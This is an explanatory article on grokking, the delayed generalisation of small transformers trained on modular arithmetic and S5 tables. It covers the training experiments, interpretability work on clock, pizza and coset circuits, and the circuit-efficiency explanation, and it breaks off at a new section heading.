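# Grokking and scale: what the generalisation failures of small networks trained on algebra say about large neural networks

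## What happened when small networks were trained on algebra tables?

Grokking is a pattern seen in some neural networks during training. The network fits all of its training examples early, keeps failing on other examples for a very long time, and then begins to get those right too, without any change to the data or settings. A group at OpenAI described it in January 2022, after training small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where to grok something is to understand it so completely that you become part of it. The OpenAI networks had about 400,000 adjustable numbers. The most powerful language models of early 2024 had up to a trillion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), and it is an open question how far findings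 from the small networks apply to the large ones.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights. Each training step compares the network's answers on a batch of examples with the correct ones and combines the errors into a single number, called the loss. A procedure called the optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One full pass through the training examples is called an epoch.

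A network with enough weights can reach a low training loss by memorisation, which means fitting its examples one at a time, much as a lookup table would. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything more general. To test for that, researchers hold back part of the data during training and then measure the network's accuracy on it. Papers on grokking use "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably for this held-back part. Success on it is called generalisation, and a network that does well on its training examples but badly on the held-back ones has overfitted.

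Training loss and test loss usually fall together at first. When test loss starts to rise, a sign of overfitting, engineers usually stop training. Weight decay is a common way to delay overfitting. At each step, the optimiser also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. This favours solutions with small weights, because a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero.

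The OpenAI experiments used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its attention layers combine information from different positions in the sequence to predict what comes next.

### The tables

Modular arithmetic works like a clock face. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2. Division also works when the modulus is prime. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 4 modulo 7, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A table can list the results of any such operation. The table for division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because it leaves out division by zero.

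Some of the tables came from the group S5. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set, subject to a few rules, such as that every element has an inverse that undoes it. The elements of S5 are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and combining two of them means carrying out one reordering after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The table has 14,400 entries.

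In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in the gaps in tables like these. They trained on a random fraction of the entries and used the rest for validation. Each entry became a sequence of five tokens: the first element, a sign for the operation, the second element, an equals sign and the answer. Only the answer counted towards the loss. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings.

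The networks received the elements as arbitrary symbols. The token for 12 did not mark it as a number, as two digits or as the neighbour of 13, so the only information about it came from the equations where it occurred. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. Because the symbols are arbitrary, some operations that look different to a person are the same problem for the network. One example is multiplication modulo 7 without the zero. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. The first power is 3, the second is 2 and the third is 6. So 3 × 2 = 6 can be read as 1 + 2 = 3 on the exponents, and the whole multiplication table is an addition table modulo 6 with the symbols renamed. Division corresponds to subtraction in the same way, and the two needed about the same amount of training data.

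This odd task is useful because the table is finite and researchers can therefore check a network on every held-out entry, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out. They also know the correct rule in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a modulus p gives p² entries to memorise, while one short operation produces all of them. A memorised lookup table and the rule both fit the training set perfectly, but only the rule gives the held-out entries. With photographs or prose, there is seldom such a clean way to tell the two apart.

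### The run that took a million steps

The discovery was an accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that Alethea Power, the team's leader, told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a training run. According to MIT Technology Review, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours. Either way, a network that had appeared to be overfitting turned out to answer unseen questions correctly.

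The best-known example in the 2022 paper is division modulo 97, with half the table used as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely rose above chance (about 1%, since there are 97 possible answers) before step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. If the batches held 512 examples, the usual size in these experiments, the network went through the same 4,656 equations roughly 110,000 times in a million steps.

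The validation loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell. While it was rising, the network was getting worse on unseen entries by the measure engineers use to decide when to stop training.

Power and colleagues normally trained with weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. For the division run, they switched off weight decay and raised the budget to a million steps. They say they did this to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their comparisons on S5, weight decay was the most effective aid to generalisation they tried, and it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. The million-step figure is therefore a poor guide to the typical case.

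Later runs with weight decay give a better idea of the usual size of the effect. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, across four primes, but the delay was about 3,320 steps at modulus 97, and about 960 for addition. In *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. It fitted the training set after around 200 steps and reached full validation accuracy at about 9,100. The delay was still about 45 times as long as the fitting took, so the effect still appears without the special settings.

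The generalisation delay usually means the number of steps between high training accuracy and high test accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* instead uses a ratio, the time to generalise divided by the time to fit, which is about 1,000 or more for the division run. The ratio makes it easier to compare networks that train at different speeds, though it can make a short wait look dramatic when the network fits the training data very quickly.

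The network is unlikely to have generalised because it ran out of room to memorise, since it had more than 80 weights for every training equation. Power and colleagues also gave some of the training equations wrong answers, taken at random from other equations, so that no rule could account for them. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, at about the same point as before, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation. The networks had room for both the rule and a long list of exceptions. Nothing about the training set forced the network to find the rule, so why it eventually did needs explaining. The group did not work out what the rule looked like inside the network, but they noticed that the learned weights for modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle, an early sign of the trigonometric method that other researchers later decoded.

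### Less data, longer wait

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues measured this on S5 by recording when validation accuracy first reached 99%, with seven runs at each training set size and a longer budget of 500,000 steps. Between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data, or 144 equations, raised the median time by 40 to 50%. Compounded, that rate means a drop from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

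Having too little data normally lowers a network's final score. Here, over a range of dataset sizes, the final score stayed at 100%, but networks given less data took longer to train, so more computation could make up for missing examples. Below that range, the networks did not generalise within the training budget.

The delay shrinks as the training set grows. Power and colleagues found that grokking was typical near the smallest amount of data from which a network generalised at all, and that training and validation accuracy tended to move together with larger training sets. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran OpenAI's published code on addition modulo 97. Validation accuracy clearly lagged behind training accuracy when the network was trained on 45% or 60% of the table, but rose almost as fast with 75% or 90%. Grokking therefore occurs at intermediate dataset sizes,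 where there is enough data to generalise but too little to do so straight away.

More data does not speed up learning on every task, however. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to write out the score table of a standard method for aligning two short strings of DNA letters. The networks reached high validation accuracy soonest with an intermediate number of examples. They took longer with the largest sets, although by then the gap between training and validation had almost closed. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown. The delay between memorising and generalising is separate from the total time to learn, and shortening one need not shorten the other.

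The effect of the task is also hard to separate from the effect of the settings. Two studies trained networks to decide whether a few chosen positions in a string of ones and zeros hold an odd number of ones. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports no delay on a problem of this kind, with test accuracy passing 95% at the same time as training accuracy. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty digits, where only the first three digits counted, and got a clear case of grokking. They call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that goes away unless model size, weight decay and the amount of data are right.

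### Late, never, or on the wrong kind of input

Arguments about large networks often go wrong by treating all the failures of these small networks as the same. At least three different things can happen to a network that has fitted its training data.

A network may generalise only late in training. This is grokking in the strict sense, and the remedy is to train for longer. The practical difficulty is knowing when to test. In the division run, a test at step 50,000 would have suggested that the network had failed to generalise, but by step 1,000,000 it had succeeded. Hattie Zhou, a researcher who was not involved in the work, raised this concern with MIT Technology Review: "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

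Networks may also never generalise, at least with any amount of training tried so far. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks memorised the training entries but failed on the rest, even with 95% of the table to learn from. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same polynomial for up to 300,000 steps. The best test accuracy was 4% with 30% of the table and 18% with 90%. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) likewise sorts modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and time, and those that the networks tried so far do not learn at all.

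Given what happened with division, these runs may have been stopped too soon, and a flat curve cannot settle whether they were. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) provides better evidence and offers a hypothesis about which operations the networks can learn. Training should succeed when the operation has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which means relabelling each input separately, adding the results, and relabelling the sum. Multiplication has this form because of the trick with exponents described above. In the experiments, a two-layer network got 100% of the unseen entries right for (4x + y²)³ modulo 97. When the single term xy was added to the polynomial, test accuracy fell to 2.27%, while training accuracy was still 100%. Changing the training settings made no qualitative difference.

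The hypothesis is unproven, and the line between polynomials that networks can and cannot generalise on is less sharp than it suggests. Subtracting y from another of the polynomials left test accuracy at 72%, well short of success but far above chance. Furuta and colleagues also found that training on several polynomials together can help. Their networks did not generalise on x² + xy + y² from 30% of the table, but did much better when they were also trained on x² + y² and (x + y)² at the same time. Joint training also improved scores on harder cubic polynomials, though these levelled off short of perfect. So "never" can only apply to this kind of network, training method and data.

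Lack of capacity is not a good explanation for the failure. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* describes a network with hand-set weights, in which some parts multiply and another part adds the results. It fills in whole tables for polynomials on which ordinary training fails. The comparison is not exact, because that network has a more elaborate design than the ones that failed. But a transformer that can memorise 95% of a table could almost certainly have memorised the other 5% too, had those entries been in the training set. If so, the same transformer has some setting of its weights that gives every answer correctly, but training on the 95% does not lead to it.

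Networks that really lack the capacity for an operation fail on the training data too. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built networks whose output is always a mixture of a few fixed wave patterns, however many units they have. When the target operation lay outside that mixture, training accuracy stayed at chance. When it lay inside, the network learned it almost at once, with no gap between training and test. None of the 585 runs showed memorisation, and so none showed grokking, which requires a network to memorise first.

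A modular table cannot reveal the remaining failure, which occurs on new kinds of input. In the division experiment, each of the 97 numerators appears in about 48 training equations, so the validation entries are new pairings of symbols the network has seen many times. Power and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on teaching algorithms to networks used tasks such as copying, sorting or multi-digit arithmetic, with as many training examples as the network could use. Researchers often tested these networks on longer inputs, which requires out-of-distribution generalisation. A network that has grokked addition modulo 97 and scores perfectly on held-out entries still has no trained embedding for a ninety-eighth symbol and no practice at adding three numbers.

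### What "says something about large networks" can mean

People mean different things when they say that grokking matters for commercial language models. The claim can be true even though no such model is trained on half of a division table for 110,000 epochs.

In the most literal sense, a large model groks a task when it starts to succeed on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Evidence for this has to come from training curves. A large model learns many tasks at once, so a single score could hide this delay. Pearce and colleagues raise the possibility that the largest models "may be grokking many things at different speeds". Power and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether more computation can make up for less data on other datasets.

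A second meaning concerns the networks' internal workings. Large networks might contain the same algorithms as the small ones, or the same forces in training might push them from memorising towards a rule. This could be true without any visible delay, because a large model might learn the small network's method of addition quickly. A late jump in a large model could also have a quite different cause. Similar curves are therefore weak evidence, and settling the question requires examining the network's internals or intervening in its training. Furuta and colleagues doubt that the match is close. They found that, even among modular operations, parts of a network that had grokked one task often did not help with another, and they conclude that grokking may not always share its dynamics with ordinary machine learning.

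A more modest claim, about method, is that small networks may be a good place to develop ways of measuring and taking apart a network, whatever large models turn out to do. Eric Michaud of MIT told Quanta Magazine that the grokking setup is "like a good model organism" for deep learning, and Pearce and colleagues call modular addition the fruit fly of the field. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, but they had to check, gene by gene, what carried over to people. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told the same magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the tasks that networks now perform. His objection applies most strongly to the claim about shared algorithms. A measuring technique could still be useful if somebody has tried it on a large network and found that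 it works there.

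## What does the network learn before its test score moves?

Power and colleagues saw a circle in the weights of one of their networks but did not work out the rule behind it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule that a network learned for addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table, about 3,830 of its 12,769 entries, with strong weight decay. The network fitted the training entries early and reached almost 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 epochs, by which time it had been gradually learning the rule for thousands of epochs.

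### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, a seventh of a turn apart for modulo 7, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer.

The network has no direct way to handle angles. Its embedding stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its point on the circle. For 5 these are (−0.22, −0.97), and for 4 they are (−0.90, −0.43). The attention layer and the layer of simple units after it then combine the two points, using identities from school trigonometry:

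cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4 the results are −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between the computed point and the point for c. This score is cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Here the candidate 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62 each.

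The right answer wins, but the lead shrinks as the modulus grows. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network gets a safer lead by doing the same calculation on several circles and adding the scores. On a circle of frequency k, counting up by one moves k places around instead of one place, so numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. Modulo 7 there are three different frequencies, and the scores for 5 + 4 are:

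| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every wrong answer scores high on one circle and low on the others. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so its lead grows from 0.38 with one circle to 3.5 with three. There are 56 frequencies modulo 113, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

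### Evidence from inside the network

The main tool was Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The trained embedding had noticeable weight on only six of the 56 frequencies, whereas an embedding with no structure would spread over all of them. The later layers used five of those six. In 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) reproduced 95% of the variation in the final scores.

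A network could contain waves that don't affect its answers. To rule this out, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a computation and measuring how the network performs without it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making performance slightly worse. The researchers also blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the units influence the answer. The loss then rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

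This is unusually complete evidence for one network. The group found broadly similar results with other primes, other amounts of data and more layers. Researchers have disagreed more about how the network gets from two points on a circle to their sum.

### A gradual change behind a sudden curve

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in versions of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually inside the network before its test accuracy jumps.

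Restricted loss is the loss when only the five important frequencies contribute to the answer, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those five frequencies removed. Removing them barely changes the loss while the network relies on memorisation, but raises it once the network relies on the circles, even on examples it has trained on many times.

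The two measures divide training into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasts until about epoch 1,400. During this phase, training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, because the network is fitting its examples without using the circles.

The next phase, circuit formation, lasts about 8,000 epochs and ends around epoch 9,400. Training loss stays low and test loss stays high throughout, but excluded loss rises steadily, so the network is coming to depend on the five frequencies even for examples it had already memorised. Restricted loss starts to fall, and the total size of the weights shrinks.

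In the cleanup phase, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and the memorised solution disappears. Test loss drops suddenly in this phase, after the general circuit has formed.

A made-up example using the modulo 7 scores shows how steady growth can produce a sudden change. Suppose that the three circles together favour the right answer by 3.5 at full strength, and that leftovers from memorisation favour some wrong answer by 2. The network gets this entry wrong until the circles reach 57% of their full strength, and right from then on. If most unseen entries cross their thresholds at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though the circuit has grown smoothly. Cleanup speeds up the change by reducing the 2. But counting answers as right or wrong is only part of the explanation. Test loss, which also reflects how confident each mistake is, stayed high too, because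 the memorised part still outweighed the circles on unseen entries.

Later work supports this general order. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same three phases in a network trained on S5. Some of their runs grokked in two steps, because the network learned different components at different times. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay removes noise and leaves a small set of frequencies.

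For large models, the main limitation of these measures is that they depend on hindsight. Calculating restricted loss requires a list of the important frequencies, which the researchers got by analysing the network after training. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that they cannot predict when the jump will come. They showed that a network can progress steadily while its test curve is flat, but somebody monitoring a new network on a new task would not know what to measure.

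### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because it multiplies one set of values by another. Simple units add their inputs and set negative totals to zero, which makes multiplication difficult. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the attention layer cannot do the multiplication. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value, so the layer only added the two embeddings.

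Both kinds learned to add perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the method described above, which they named the clock. The networks with constant attention seemed to use another method, the pizza, which is based on the midpoint between the points for the two numbers. For any fixed answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in. This requires absolute values, which simple units can easily compute, but no multiplication.

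The pizza method works poorly when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where w is the angle between successive numbers. For example, at frequency 1, three sums that equal 2 modulo 7 give the correct answer different scores: 1 for 1 + 1, 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3.

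Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network, where the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle and the clock formula for about 75%. They also tested each network with only some of its circles. The pizza network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got 100% with three. Using several circles therefore widens the lead in a pizza network and also helps cover blind spots, since pairs that fall in the blind spot of one circle are usually well separated on another.

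Which method a network learned depended on the settings. When the researchers gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method over a fairly narrow range. Wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention than narrower ones did.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves. The test would also have excluded many networks whose embeddings were nearly circular. Even so, the five-frequency network is one well-understood solution, and other networks with perfect scores may look quite different inside.

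### Representations or cosets?

A similar disagreement arose over the reorderings in S5. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the circle method is one case of a more general method. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. S5 has several possible sets of matrices. The simplest gives each reordering the number 1 or −1, and another uses four-by-four matrices.

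On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then compares the product with each candidate answer using the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. In the network studied most closely, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the final scores, and removing the corresponding parts of the network ruined its performance.

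*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task and found no evidence that they multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of 1 and −1. It found units that respond to cosets, which are sets of group elements with something in common, such as the 24 reorderings that put object 5 in place 1. Each unit receives one number from each of the two inputs, and the numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the unit's coset. An active unit therefore rules out that coset, for example by showing that object 5 is not in place 1, and enough of these exclusions identify the answer.

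Stander and colleagues found that, across 228 networks, more than 99% of the units concentrated on cosets at least partly, and most did so almost perfectly. They also replaced the units' usual function, which cuts off negative totals, with the absolute value, which the networks had never trained with. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. The coset account predicts this result and the matrix account does not, because in the coset account the circuit depends on whether the total is zero. The researchers argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well.

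Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team had described part of a larger structure. The units use the matrices that Chughtai's team identified, but they apply them to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. Since many rearrangements leave a given vector in place, the units also give the same response across whole cosets. This explained why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first needs only five vectors, and a complete circuit for it takes 25 units, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 units.

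Wu and colleagues also set a stricter standard of proof. A complete explanation should provide a faster way to prove how accurate a network is than running it on every input. They trained 100 networks on S5 and wrote programs that used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With their own explanation, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and computing it took about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half the networks, they got no guarantee, and in many of these they found units that departed from the expected pattern. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. It could still be true, because the proof can also fail if the explanation is poorly translated into a program. But when the team repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction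 as before, so such interventions can refute an explanation more easily than they can confirm it.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a language model in the same way. The most careful team claimed to understand only about half of the networks, even though each had one hidden layer and the researchers had every possible input and a century of relevant mathematics to work with.

### One algorithm after all?

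The disputes bear on a wider hypothesis called universality, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. If it is true, understanding a circuit in one network helps explain others. Chughtai and colleagues found support for a weak version. All their networks seemed to learn solutions from the same family, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different members of that family, and different numbers of them.

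Two papers from 2025 with overlapping authors argue that the solutions for modular addition have more in common than earlier work suggested. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares these solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of numbers called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

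A prime modulus can't be split into factors this way, but networks can do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on a particular circle. In the table for 5 + 4, for example, the candidates with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and at frequency 3 they are 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets.

This also explains why a network can work with few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 with probability at least one half. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew at about the predicted rate.

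Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, does not arise naturally. They grouped the units that share a frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs form over every pair of numbers. In the clock networks, including one downloaded from Zhong's team, it was the same flat disc as in the pizza networks. Statistics over hundreds of trained networks gave the same result. Only a design that kept the two embeddings separate, instead of adding or mixing them, produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring). The disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

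The case for a shared first step is strong. Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends partly on how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. Zhong's measurements of the final scores differed between the two kinds of network, so they are not interchangeable in every respect. The shape comparison used networks trained on 90% of the table, far more than in the usual grokking experiments, so it concerns the solutions networks end up with and has little bearing on the delay.

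All of this work examines what a trained network computes. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that there is still no full explanation of why training finds waves at all. Training does not have to find them just because they can represent modular addition. The paper looks for an explanation in the statistics of the training examples, which determine the direction of the first changes to the weights.

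### The network keeps changing after the jump

Researchers often examine a network at the moment it groks and treat what they find as the finished solution. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) tested this practice, mainly by measuring the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions the embedding spreads over. A circle takes up two directions, so a network that relies on a few circles should end up with a low effective rank.

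Most of the tests used small networks without attention, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for up to 200,000 steps. Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at a different level in each set of runs. The effective rank was still high when test accuracy passed 90%, and then fell for a long time. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The rank at the moment of grokking was typically three to five times its final value. It took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the network had taken to grok.

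A measurement taken when the test score jumps can also hide differences between networks. Two networks with neighbouring weight sizes had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking. After long training, one network's rank had fallen only to 42, while the other's had fallen to 12. The network at 42 had never quite reached perfect accuracy.

The error was smaller in transformers, where early readings were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. One cause seems to be layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activity inside a network to a standard size. In a transformer without it, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time of grokking. When Truong added layer normalisation and changed nothing else, the figure was 25%. This comparison used few runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The transformer that Nanda's team studied had no layer normalisation, so its timing may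 be a poor guide to the timing in practical transformers, most of which include a step of this kind.

Different measurements also change at different times. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of the Fourier circuit's synchronisation reached its final level, on average, about 1,700 steps before grokking. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition the last layer usually becomes organised before the embedding settles. So the general circuit can be working while other parts of the network are still changing.

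Training for longer and measuring again can still mislead, because a measurement can change after a long plateau. In some runs with little weight decay, the effective rank was about 22 at grokking and stayed level for a while. Well after that, the overall size of the weights roughly doubled and the rank dropped to about 4.

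## Why does generalisation come so late?

A network that gets every training example right still has a loss above zero. The usual loss for choosing among several answers, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct one. A function called softmax computes these probabilities from the network's scores for the answers. Doubling every score leaves the chosen answers unchanged but makes the network more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it already gets right. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after training accuracy reaches 100%. Explanations of grokking differ over which of these later changes matter and why they take so long.

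### Two circuits competing for weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from two opposing forces. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the network's output scores up, which usually takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where the two forces balance.

Suppose the network contains two circuits, parts that each carry out one identifiable computation. One has memorised the training entries and the other follows the rule. Both raise the correct answer's score on training examples, and both add to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. If the rule-following circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty by strengthening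 that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy rises once the rule-following circuit affects the scores on unseen entries more than the memorising circuit does.

The rise comes late only if the rule-following circuit also forms more slowly. Varma's team tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Training could change only how strongly each table counted. One table was right on every entry, and the other was right on the training entries but confidently wrong on the rest. The simulation grokked when the all-correct table needed less weight but gained strength more slowly. When that table needed more weight, test loss never fell, and when both tables gained strength at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them, because the researchers built them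 into it.

A memorising circuit has to store every extra training example, while a rule already covers it. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule stays equally efficient. The team calls the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size. Suppose that, to produce scores of a given strength, the rule needs 30 units of weight norm at any dataset size, and memorisation needs 10 units plus 1 more for every 100 examples. The critical size is then 2,000 examples. Below that, weight decay favours memorisation, and training for longer would not produce generalisation. The critical size should not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more.

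Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure separately how much weight norm memorising and following the rule require. Some networks got random answers as training data, so they could only memorise. Others got enough of the real table that more than 95% of the size of their scores came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce scores of the same size, but the rule-following networks did not. The norm required varied a lot with the random starting weights, however, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less than some of those that had learned the rule.

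### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory implies that grokking should be reversible. If a network has learned the rule and then trains on fewer examples than the critical size, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution again. The researchers trained networks on the full addition table until the networks got every answer right, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero. They called this ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and stayed the same across a range of weight decay strengths, as the theory predicts. They found the same pattern on other tasks.

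Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These networks lost theirs when they trained on less of the old material, with nothing new added. Ungrokking also counts against the idea that grokking is simply a slow search for a good internal representation, because these networks already had one and lost it.

The theory also predicts that training might settle on a mixture of the two circuits when the training set is close to the critical size, where they are about equally efficient. Test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway. The team looked for this semi-grokking in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six runs ended with clearly middling accuracy, and the one the paper shows in detail reached 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before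 generalising fully. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because semi-grokking was only a possibility under the theory, and the researchers suspected that many of the partial runs would have generalised fully with more time.

In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that the team's attempts at quantitative predictions had generally failed. The simulation assumed that a circuit's scores grow as a fixed power of its weight norm, but the author said that nearly all the evidence from real networks seemed to contradict this. The team had also not tested how the critical dataset size changes with network size, although the author expected larger networks to behave in broadly the same way.

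The theory has two gaps that matter more for other kinds of network. It assumes that the rule forms slowly without explaining why. It also relies on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it, including the one in OpenAI's million-step division run. Varma's team suggested that gradient descent itself has a weaker tendency towards efficient solutions, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower.

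### Starting with weights that are too large

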